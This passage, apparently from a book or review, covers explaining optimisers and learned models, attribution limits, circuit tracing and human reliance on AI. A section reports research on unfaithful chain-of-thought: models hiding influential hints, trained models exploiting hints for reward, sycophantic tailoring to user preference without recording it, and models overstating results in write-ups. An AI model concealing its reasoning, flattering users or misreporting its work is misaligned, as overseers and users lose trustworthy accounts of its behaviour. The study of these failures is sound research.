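Fyvie and colleagues applied this to two algorithms and three benchmarks, with strings of 40 digits and 100 runs for each combination of settings. One was a genetic algorithm. The other, population-based incremental learning, keeps a separate probability for each digit and draws new candidates from those probabilities. On Trap5, the genetic algorithm's loadings showed all eight groups of five digits. The other algorithm's loadings showed none, which makes sense because it treats every digit separately. The explanation therefore revealed a real difference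 between the two searches, but it also simplified them heavily. The first three components covered 36% to 47% of the variation among the genetic algorithm's candidates, and only 22% to 29% for the other algorithm.

Fyvie and colleagues then compared the loadings with the rankings from surrogate models built on the same runs. If two different methods pick out the same variables, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either. They describe most of the agreement as strong, but the correlations range from −0.11 to 0.91, and seven of the eighteen are below 0.5. The lowest comes from the benchmark with alternating digits. That benchmark has two perfect answers, each the reverse of the other, so opposite results may partly cancel out when averaged over many runs. Near-equal solutions therefore make a summary of many runs hard to interpret, as well as making a single answer hard to justify.

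Fyvie, McCall and Christie (2025), in a second paper also titled *Towards Explainable Metaheuristics*, extended the method to problems whose variables can take any value in a range. They analysed 9,600 runs of four metaheuristics on 24 benchmark functions with ten variables each. They divided each run into stages according to how much of its total improvement it had achieved, and measured which variables contributed most to the population's position at each stage. On function F3, three of the algorithms relied mainly on variables 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the fourth relied mainly on 3, 4, 5 and 8.

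The results of those searches differed far more. On F3, the genetic algorithm's typical best answer was 0.01 above the known minimum of 129.88. Differential evolution, another of the three algorithms with identical lists, typically ended 23.55 above it. A user could not have told from the explanation which answer was almost perfect and which was poor, because it was the same for both. On F23, a very rugged function with many equally good optima, no small set of variables stood out for any of the algorithms, so there was little to report.

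Trajectory mining is mainly useful to people who design algorithms, and the earlier of these two papers names researchers and developers as its intended audience. *Explainable Optimisation through Online and Offline Hyper-heuristics* (Yates, Keedwell and Kheiri, 2024) serves a similar audience with charts of which search moves a program used, when, and in what combinations. A developer could use these charts to drop moves that never help, but they would be of very little use to the company representative who has to explain why a customer comes last on the schedule.

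### Partial solutions and decision trees

Catalano and colleagues look for patterns that good solutions share. A pattern, or partial solution, fixes some variables and leaves the rest open. In the packing problem, "C in, A out" is a partial solution that covers three feasible packings: C alone, BC and CD. The method scores each pattern on three criteria. Simplicity is the number of variables left open. Mean fitness is the average score of the candidates that contain the pattern. Atomicity measures whether the fixed parts belong together, so that the method doesn't combine two unrelated good features into one complicated pattern.

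To calculate atomicity for a pattern with two fixed parts, X and Y, let p be the share of the total fitness that belongs to candidates with a given feature. The score is

p(X and Y) × ln[ p(X and Y) / (p(X) × p(Y)) ]

and it is positive when good candidates combine the two parts more often than chance would suggest. With more than two parts, the method compares each part with the rest of the pattern and takes the lowest score. The ten feasible packings, including the empty bag, have a total value of 114. Those with C but without A account for 48 of it, those with C for 48, and those without A for 72. The score for "C in, A out" is

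0.42 × ln[ 0.42 / (0.42 × 0.63) ] ≈ 0.19

The same formula gives about −0.03 for "B in, C in". So the method would treat "C in, A out" as a unit, because A and C compete for the same space, but would not treat the winning pair, B and C, as one. Packings that contain "C in, A out" are worth 16 on average, against 11.4 for all ten packings. This partly explains why BC is good, but not why it beats CD, which contains the same pattern.

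Catalano and colleagues tested the search for patterns on three benchmarks where they knew which patterns it should find. With 10,000 random candidates as data, the best version found the complete set in 100% of runs on one benchmark, 94% on another and 93% on the third, a 25-digit trap problem like the one above. When the researchers first let a genetic algorithm improve the candidates for ten generations, success on the trap problem fell to 51%. They suggest hitch-hiking as a possible cause.

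Singh and colleagues got clearer explanations from the full run than from its first generation, but that generation had only 100 candidates, so the two findings are compatible. They do suggest different uses, however. A large random sample is good evidence about the problem, and patterns mined from it can describe what good solutions have in common even if nobody has run a search. Because the sample doesn't come from a search, these patterns don't explain how any particular search reached its answer.

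Partial solutions do explain where an answer came from when the search builds the answer from them. Catalano and colleagues also built complete solutions by picking patterns from the collection, merging compatible ones, and filling any gaps at random. The patterns in such a solution produced it, so they explain it faithfully, except for the random filling. With enough evaluations, this method reliably solved the trap problem, while an ordinary genetic algorithm almost always got stuck. However, scoring one pattern took 50 to 100 times as long as scoring one full solution. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmarks are simpler than real problems, which may not have neat patterns to find.

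Staff rostering is a harder and more realistic test. *Explaining a staff rostering problem using partial solutions* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2025) explains a roster through the rota assignments of groups of workers who affect one another, along with the reasons why they do. An explanation might be that three people have staggered rotas because together they keep the number of staff steady on Saturdays. This applies to the actual roster and also shows something general about the problem, that nobody can change one of those three rotas without considering the other two. Such an explanation is much closer to what a worker would ask about than a list of influential variables.

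A collection of patterns can still be long and unordered. *Interpretable decision trees to predict solution fitness* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2025) arranges patterns in a decision tree that predicts how good a candidate is. For the bag, the first question could be whether a packing has C in and A out. If so, the tree predicts a value of 16, and if not, about 9.4. The next question could be whether B is in. The whole tree summarises the problem, and the path through it for one packing explains that packing's predicted score. On data from a genetic algorithm, one version of these trees improved R², a measure of how much of the variation in fitness a model predicts, by 4.4% to 9.3% among the shallower trees, which are the ones people can read. The tree explains only the predicted score, which may be wrong for an unusual solution.

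All these benchmarks test whether a method recovers a structure the researchers already know. User studies are needed to find out whether the explanations help anyone decide when to accept a plan.

### Optimisers that follow simple rules

Restricting the optimiser to solutions that follow a simple rule can also avoid the need for such explanations. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, distinguish this from explaining a solution afterwards. An explanation gives a reason why a finished solution fits the problem, while an interpretable rule lets people work out the solution from the problem itself. The approach suits organisations that repeatedly solve similar problems, such as a firm that plans its routes every morning.

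In their framework, the modeller lists possible scenarios with their probabilities and decides what kinds of rule people can follow. In the main version, the rule is a small decision tree with one fixed solution at the end of each branch. The optimiser chooses the tree's questions and solutions together to minimise the average cost over the scenarios.

Suppose the values of C and D change from day to day, and three kinds of day are equally common:

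| Kind of day | Value of C | Value of D | Best pack | Pack under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 5 | BC, worth 19 | BC, worth 19 |
| C is cheap | 8 | 5 | AB, worth 17 | AB, worth 17 |
| D is dear | 12 | 8 | CD, worth 20 | BC, worth 19 |

The best rule with a single question is "if C is worth at least 10, take B and C; otherwise take A and B". Anyone can apply it and know in advance what they will be carrying. Over the three days it earns 55, where a free choice would earn 56, a loss of less than 2%. A second question, about the value of D, would remove the loss but make the rule longer. Goerigk and Hartisch tested shortest-path problems on artificial and real-world data and found that the loss from requiring interpretability "can be very small".

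A worker can retrace an output of this kind from the day's data to the pack. But the rule itself, including the limit of 10 and the restriction to two packs, comes from an optimisation over many scenarios, and Goerigk and Hartisch say they don't claim this part is interpretable. People may mind that less, because they can try out a fixed rule for months, whereas an ordinary optimiser may produce an unfamiliar plan every day.

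A fixed solution can also be too rigid, since a rule that prescribes every street is useless when one of them is closed. Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues (2024), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, therefore propose rules that prescribe only the main features of a solution. In their example, a drive across Chicago, they divide a network of 538 junctions into eleven districts. A decision tree uses the day and time to select a sequence of districts, and the driver chooses the streets. They note that this would suit a courier who knows the city, but that a tourist arriving at the airport would be better off with an exact route.

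To measure the value lost by requiring interpretability, they use a scale on which 0 is the result of using one fixed solution in every scenario and 1 is the result of solving each scenario to optimality. The distance from 1 approximates the loss. On the three days above, the best fixed pack is BC, which earns 53 in total. The rule earns 55 and the optimum is 56, so the rule scores (55 − 53)/(56 − 53), or about 0.67. The rule therefore gives up a third of what a firm could gain by adapting to the day, but less than 2% of the total value. Both figures are correct, so whether the loss looks small depends a good deal on which one an author reports.

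Their packing experiments used 16 items, whose values varied, and ten scenarios for fitting the rules. The rules divided the weight limit among categories of items and let the user choose items within each category. Rules with fewer categories, which leave more to the user, came closer to the optimum. On new scenarios, trees with two branches from a fast heuristic nearly always beat trees with four branches from an exact method, which may have fitted its trees too closely to so few scenarios.

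The experiments also assume that the user always makes the best possible choice within the rule. If all the items are in one category, the rule specifies only how many kilograms the bag holds, and the simulated user then solves the entire packing problem perfectly. Such a rule is extremely simple and causes no loss on this measure, but it does not help a real packer. Goerigk and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the problem less well could do worse with so much freedom.

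## Why the output of a learned model is hard to explain

People can usually explain an optimiser's answer by its constraints and objective, even if nobody can follow the search. In a knapsack problem, for example, items B and C go in the bag because they fit and are worth 19 together. A learned model's objective is a low total error over past cases. That doesn't explain any one prediction, so the explanation has to come from the model's weights.

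### Why the arithmetic gives no reasons

A clerk who spent 32 years reading a bank's billion payments would at least understand every line. A language model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each token, and a typical line of its log would look like this:

0.0173 × −0.482 = −0.00834

The only explanation for why the weight is 0.0173 is that training adjusted it many times, each time by a small amount meant to reduce the error on some batch of examples. Training produced the 4.6 in the courier model in the same way. That number means "minutes per stop" because the model has only one weight and one input, so there was nothing else for it to measure.

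The other number, −0.482, is the output of a unit (or neuron) earlier in the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single neuron often represents a mixture of unrelated concepts. People therefore can't interpret the log by labelling each neuron with one concept. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them.

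A courier model could fit three conditions into two units like this:

| Condition | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 | 0 |
| School holiday | −1 | 2 |
| Roadworks | −1 | −2 |

If two conditions hold on the same day, their rows add up, so a rainy day in the school holidays gives (1, 2). A later part of the network can test for a condition by multiplying each of these values by the matching value in the condition's row and adding the results. For (1, 2), the test gives 2 for rain, 3 for holiday and −5 for roadworks, so the positive scores correctly identify rain and holiday. The scheme works for every combination except all three conditions together, which give (0, 0), the same as a day with none. But a value of −1 on unit 1 alone could mean either a school holiday or roadworks. A large network combines conditions in this way across many thousands of units, and nobody has a table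 of what the rows mean.

### What random training adds

The weights also depend on the random seed. Suppose two models trained with different seeds each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they make their mistakes on separate questions, they disagree on 10% + 10% = 20% of the questions. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and if they make the same mistakes, they never disagree. Each model's accuracy is 90% in all three cases, so a user can't infer from it how often the models disagree.

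Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often equally accurate models disagree on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could not distinguish the models' accuracies, except for two of the 1,000 models. The 50 models were still not unanimous on 1.2% of cases for one design on blood-cell images, and on 50% of cases for another design on breast ultrasound.

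Any two of those 50 models would disagree less often than the full set fails to be unanimous. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, provided that the models are well calibrated as a group. For example, if 70% of the models answer yes to each question in a set, and yes is correct for 70% of those questions, two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. A single model is wrong if it answers yes when the truth is no (0.7 × 0.3) or no when the truth is yes (0.3 × 0.7), which also comes to 42%. By this result, two models with 90% accuracy would disagree on about 10% of cases, half the 20% they would reach if they never erred on the same case.

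For patients on whom the models disagree, part of the reason a model called a case benign is that the developers happened to use one random seed and not another. A doctor has no number for judging which of two diagnoses is right, whereas a dispatcher can compare two routes by length and take the shorter one. Disagreement among the models flags some doubtful cases, but it misses the images on which all 50 models gave the same wrong answer.

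Firms face the same problem, known as "churn". *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that retraining can change individual predictions without improving accuracy, even if the old and new models learn from identical data, and that these changes disrupt whatever the firm has built around the old model.

Two models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) varied one source of randomness at a time in pools of 100 networks: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Different starting weights often caused the most disagreement between models of nearly equal accuracy. Models that gave the same answer still differed in which inputs appeared to matter most. On the three datasets that were tables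 of numbers, different starting weights generally produced the least overlap in those inputs. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference.

The lists came from attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Apicella and colleagues don't treat the lists as evidence of what happens inside the networks. They are right to be cautious, because an attribution can correctly measure contribution as its method defines it and still mislead people about the model.

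### What an attribution leaves out

SHAP is one of the most common attribution methods. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the partners. The method starts from a baseline, switches the inputs on one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. It then averages over every possible order. For a model f with two inputs that are both on, and a baseline with both off, the first input's share is

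½ × [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ × [f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

Suppose a courier's model outputs 1 if it predicts a delay and 0 if it doesn't, and that today there is both rain and roadworks. One version of the model predicts a delay only if both conditions hold (AND). Another predicts a delay if either holds (OR). The contributions are:

| Order of switching on | AND: rain | AND: roadworks | OR: rain | OR: roadworks |
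|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Roadworks first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Both versions predict a delay, with half the credit going to rain and half to roadworks. Suppose a customer asks whether the parcel would be on time if the roadworks finished. It would be under AND, but under OR the rain is enough by itself to delay it. The attributions are identical, so the customer can't use them to answer the question.

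*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, as ½ + ½ = 1 − 0 does here. A method is linear if, whenever the model just adds up one contribution per input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own contribution. SHAP has both properties, and people have often taken them as a reason to trust it.

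The theorem compares such a method with guessing. Suppose someone sees attributions of ½ and ½ and has to say whether removing the roadworks would change the prediction. If she says yes with probability p, she is right about AND with probability p and about OR with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, the same total she could get without seeing the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for model classes about as flexible as neural networks, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a total above 1.

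The proof deals with inputs that vary continuously, so AND and OR only illustrate it. The number of stops on a round is a closer example. With a single input, completeness alone fixes the attribution, which is today's prediction minus the baseline prediction. A model that allows 4.6 minutes a stop predicts 69 minutes for today's 15 stops and 46 for a baseline of 10, so the attribution is 23 minutes. A neural network could give the same two predictions, and therefore the same attribution, but reach a peak at 14 stops and fall after that. One more stop would raise the first model's prediction and lower the network's.

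A positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. Researchers have relied on both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule didn't affect the outcome.

The theorem concerns what a user can guarantee over a whole class of models, so SHAP may still describe some of them correctly. It works well for a linear model such as "4.6 minutes a stop". But Bilodeau and colleagues found that these methods can fail on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know, then run the model repeatedly to find out. The customer's question needs only one extra run, with the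 roadworks switched off.

Running the model with changed inputs can also mislead. Under OR, switching off either the rain or the roadworks alone changes nothing, so a user who tests one input at a time would conclude that neither matters. Likewise, in the packing problem, no single change improved A with B, but changing two items at once did. Two inputs have only four combinations to test, but thirty have over a billion, so running the model is far better suited to answering a specific question than to explaining the prediction in general.

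### Reasoning written in words

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can use this text to retrace an output only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one of the options, such as the user's own guess or a leaked answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

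Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged an influential hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate was also higher for hints that came from the user's opinion (53.9%) than for hints that invited the model to stay consistent with an earlier answer (35.5%).

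These percentages are less precise than they look. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the hidden "thinking" text but only 28.6% of the answers, so a customer who sees only the answer has a much less complete record of what influenced it than a developer who also sees the thinking text.

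Exam questions with planted hints are an artificial test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to how people use assistants that read their email and files. The researchers asked 15 models for a view on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's mailbox.

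The answers followed the user's preference between 43% and 58% of the time in every condition. Gema and colleagues then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool. The second gap was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. The overall risk depends on both rates. If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40% of those, then

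0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3

so 30% of all answers follow the preference with no record of the decision. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the user's message and the tool. Assistants that fetch their own information may therefore leave the poorest record exactly where users have the least idea what went in.

Even an accurate record of a model's reasoning may not show which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures the importance of a step by restarting the model many times from just before and just after it. If the model reaches its eventual answer in 52% of restarts from before the step and 94% from after it, the step's importance is 42 percentage points. Those figures come from a geometry problem in which a remark about a possible error led the model to correct a wrong sign,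 although an earlier remark in almost the same words had changed nothing.

Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A model trained for the task did fairly well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on those with right answers. Du and colleagues also found that, for a small model, switching on extended reasoning raised the share of solutions that were already likely to succeed at the first step from 24% to 61%. In such cases, the pages of reasoning that follow look like the work that produced the answer, but they may contain few steps that change the outcome.

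Models' accounts of finished work can also be unreliable. In an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, two models tried to invent a new training method and overstated their results in their write-ups. An overstated result is easier to catch than a missing reason, because a reader can compare the reported result with the experiment.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers can also study a model's internal computation instead of relying on what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. Asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. When the researchers traced the computation, they found a different method. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another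 used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Combining these results gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text.

Circuit tracing deals with superposition by replacing the tangled units with something easier to read. The procedure has four main steps:

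1. Researchers train a replacement for part of the network. It imitates the original's calculations with millions of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They run one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. This gives an attribution graph.
3. They remove the weaker features and connections, then group and label the rest.
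4. They test the resulting account by changing features inside the original model.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly reasoned in two steps and partly recalled an association.

Explaining a model through a replacement loses much of what the original does. The largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the replacement match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. The graphs also take as given the model's attention patterns, which move information between words, so they show what information moved but not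 why. Pruning a graph to about a tenth of its features loses a fifth of the behaviour it explains, and can still leave hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The tools have since come to take less work to use and become more widely available. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for building replacements and tests it on two small public models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacements reproduced 70% to 80% of the variation in the signals they imitate. About 80% of the influence in the graphs ran through features and the rest through correction terms. These percentages are not comparable with the "quarter of prompts", which was a judgement about whether people had learned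 anything. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling that researchers used to do by hand.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a replacement calculates differently from the original, which makes it hard to connect the explanation with the weights. They instead split the weights into simple pieces that add up to the original network, and look for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces. To test whether the other pieces are unnecessary, an adversarial procedure removes the mixture of them that would do the most damage. If the output stays much the same, the remaining pieces are a good candidate for what the network used. They traced how a model closes brackets and chooses between "his" and "her", and rewrote by hand a part of it that predicts emotions. The model has 67 million weights, and the largest one that Gema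 and colleagues tested has about 24,000 times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that understanding how even the small model computes its behaviour will take more work.

An attribution graph that is accurate for one prompt may still not answer a contrastive question, such as why the model gave this answer and not another. A feature switches on only when its score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the feature's score is 0.9, the feature is off and has no effect to trace. A small change to the prompt that adds 0.2 to the score would switch it on, and the output might then be quite different. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) proves that, where the network's response to a change is otherwise linear, the standard graph is right about every feature except those that the change switches on or off. Those can be the features needed to answer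 the contrastive question.

### Optimisers that learn, and optimisers that a language model writes

Learned models can also do the work of an optimiser. In a typical neural routing solver, a network builds a delivery plan one stop at a time. Its developers train it on many practice problems to find short routes. At each step the network calculates a probability for every customer not yet visited, and the program picks one, much as a language model picks a token. Ordinary code around the network can rule out forbidden moves, such as sending a van to a customer whose parcel won't fit.

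A dispatcher can check a neural network's delivery plan as easily as any other, since she can verify its length and time windows without knowing how it was made. The rule that chose the stops is harder to understand. If she asks why the van went to the station before the school, the log shows only that the network gave the station a probability of 0.62 and the school 0.31. To find out what the network would do with one more parcel on board, she has to run it again.

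Circuit tracing might eventually help here. The closest example so far is a chess-playing network, which also has to choose good moves from a huge number of possibilities. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports replacement layers that each reproduce more than 60% of the variation in the original layer's output. That is enough to look for chess concepts inside the network, but it leaves a substantial part of the variation in some layers unexplained.

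A language model can instead write the optimiser. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 studies of language models in optimisation, where one of the models' tasks is writing code. One way to obtain a new heuristic is to ask the model for short programs, score them on test problems, and return the best ones to the model to vary and combine. This is a genetic algorithm in which the candidates are programs and the language model does the crossover and mutation.

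The earlier heuristic for the bag added whichever item offered the most value per kilogram, and tossed a coin when A and C tied. A language model might replace the coin toss with one line of code that takes the heavier of two tied items. The program then picks C, adds B and reaches a value of 19 every time. Anyone can read that line and work out when it will fail. If the bag holds only 8 kg, for example, the rule picks C, which leaves 2 kg unfilled and gives a value of 12, while A and D would fill the bag exactly and be worth 15. A neural solver might have the same weakness, but nobody could find it by reading the weights.

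Why the model wrote the line is as hard to explain as any other output of a language model. The model may add a comment such as "heavier items waste less space", but that comment is open to the same doubts as other written reasoning, and the search may have kept the line simply because it did well on the test problems. Other code can be harder to read, and a program that has gone through hundreds of rounds of variation may contain long formulas with constants like 0.37 that nobody can interpret. If the program guides a randomised search through millions of plans, even a person who understands every line of it can't retrace how the search arrived at its plan.

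## Trust, reliance and the effect of hidden workings

A dispatcher who can't retrace a route plan still has to decide whether to send out the vans. Trust is her attitude to the planner, while trustworthiness is how well the planner does the job she needs done. Reliance is her behaviour, meaning whether she follows the plan or overrules it. She may distrust a good planner, or follow one she distrusts because the vans leave in ten minutes and she has no other plan.

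### What trust can rest on

In an influential 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See described three grounds for trusting a machine: performance, process and purpose. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three in a study of gig drivers. Performance is competence at the task, so the dispatcher may trust the planner because its routes have usually been short and on time. Process is how the system works, so she may trust the planner because she knows it checks every time window before it compares distances. Purpose is whether the system serves the people it is meant to help. A planner built to use as few vans as possible may do that very well and still be wrong for a firm that wants its drivers home by six.

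Hiding a system's workings removes most of the process ground for trust but leaves the other two. The dispatcher can still record how the routes turned out and ask what the planner's objective is. The loss matters most when something unusual happens. If a bridge closes, last year's record is weak evidence about today's routes, whereas someone who knew how the planner treats closed roads could predict whether it would handle this one.

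Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) sort the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about a particular system, including past experience with it. Only learned trust is based on evidence about the system, so matching trust to the system's quality depends on this layer.

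Risk can still be a good reason to change how much one relies on a system. Suppose that following a right output saves an hour compared with planning by hand, and following a wrong one costs L hours. If the output is right with probability p, following it pays on average when

p > L / (1 + L)

A planner that is right 80% of the time is worth following if a mistake wastes three hours, which puts the accuracy threshold at 75%, but not if a mistake wastes five, which raises it to 83%. The dispatcher's opinion of the planner is the same in both cases. When people describe their trust in a system, they don't always separate their opinion of it from their willingness to follow it. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), one participant reported trusting ChatGPT's information 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, and 70–80%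 when the answer had to be correct.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. As rates, they are:

Over-reliance = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three people each decide, question by question, whether to follow it:

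| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 75 | 74 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| All outputs followed | 90 | 78 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 6.25% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 90 | 68 |

Ana follows the system more often than Ben and would presumably report more trust in it, but Ben relies on it better. He rejects one more right output but follows 11 fewer wrong ones. Her pattern would be preferable only if rejecting a right output were more than 11 times as harmful as following a wrong one. Ana gets 80 answers right, the same number she would get by following every output.

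Cara follows the system 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy, but she chooses which outputs to follow at random and does worst of all. Calibrated trust therefore has to be higher for outputs that are more likely to be right, not just match the system's average accuracy.

Researchers calculate these rates differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten scored final decisions much as the table does. Another ten used measures that also require the person's answer from before the advice appeared, because someone whose final answer matches a wrong output may have already made the same mistake independently.

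To see the difference, suppose Ana's first answer matched the system's on ten of the 20 wrong outputs. On the other ten, she was right at first, then kept her answer five times and gave it up five times. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first keeps their answer after seeing a wrong output, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. Relative AI reliance is the share in which a person who was wrong at first switches to a right output. If Ana was wrong at first on 30 of the right outputs and switched on 25 of them, her relative AI reliance is 25/30, or 83%.

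The appendix to the review defines over-reliance in another way, as the number of right answers the person gave up divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Ana gave up 5 right answers and disagreed at first with 40 outputs, 10 wrong and 30 right, so her over-reliance is 5/40, or 12.5%. The same behaviour counts as 75% over-reliance under another published definition. Readers can compare percentages from different experiments only after checking what each was divided by.

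All these measures also require someone to know which outputs are right. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly developed them for tasks with a fixed correct answer, where the user accepts or rejects the advice. A route plan is rarely just right or wrong. It may be feasible but 4% longer than the best one. Whether a dispatcher over-relies by accepting it depends on what she would have done instead.

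### Why questionnaires miss reliance

A questionnaire is the easiest way to measure trust, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected ratings of trust, confidence, usefulness or similar. Raees and Papangelis argue that such ratings don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. People may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, without having judged whether its advice is good. They may also report low trust but use the system anyway because they have to.

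Even an honest and careful answer to "How much do you trust the system?" is a single number, but relying on a system well means treating different outputs differently. Ben and Cara might both circle 4 out of 5. Counting how often they follow the system can mislead in the same way, because their totals are almost equal. Telling them apart requires a record of which outputs each of them followed and which outputs were right.

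So far, the better measures have been used mainly in artificial conditions. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or paid online workers, and seven experiments used a simulated system. Few followed the same people over time. More experiments examined over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8), so a design that made people reject good advice could look like a success in many of the experiments.

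### Aversion and appreciation

People sometimes reject a better forecasting method because it is an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total and between 206 and 1,036 in each. In the first, 361 participants played the role of a business school admissions officer. They used information about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well each one had done compared with classmates. They were also told that analysts had built a statistical model from the records of hundreds of past students.

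The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants along with the true results. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten paid rounds. Each forecast within five percentile points of the truth earned a dollar.

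The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. Yet people who had seen it perform, even those who had watched it beat the human, had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. The result was the same whether the human forecaster was the participant or a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route thinks little of it, but may stop using a satnav that does the same.

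Anyone who expected a nearly perfect model was right to lose some confidence in it after seeing its errors. The mistake was to choose a forecaster with larger errors despite having good evidence about performance. Hidden workings can't explain the difference between the groups, because all four received the same description of the model, which listed its inputs but not its formula. In later experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

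Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and named it algorithm appreciation. Participants made a numerical estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 40 minutes, hears 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. Lay people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

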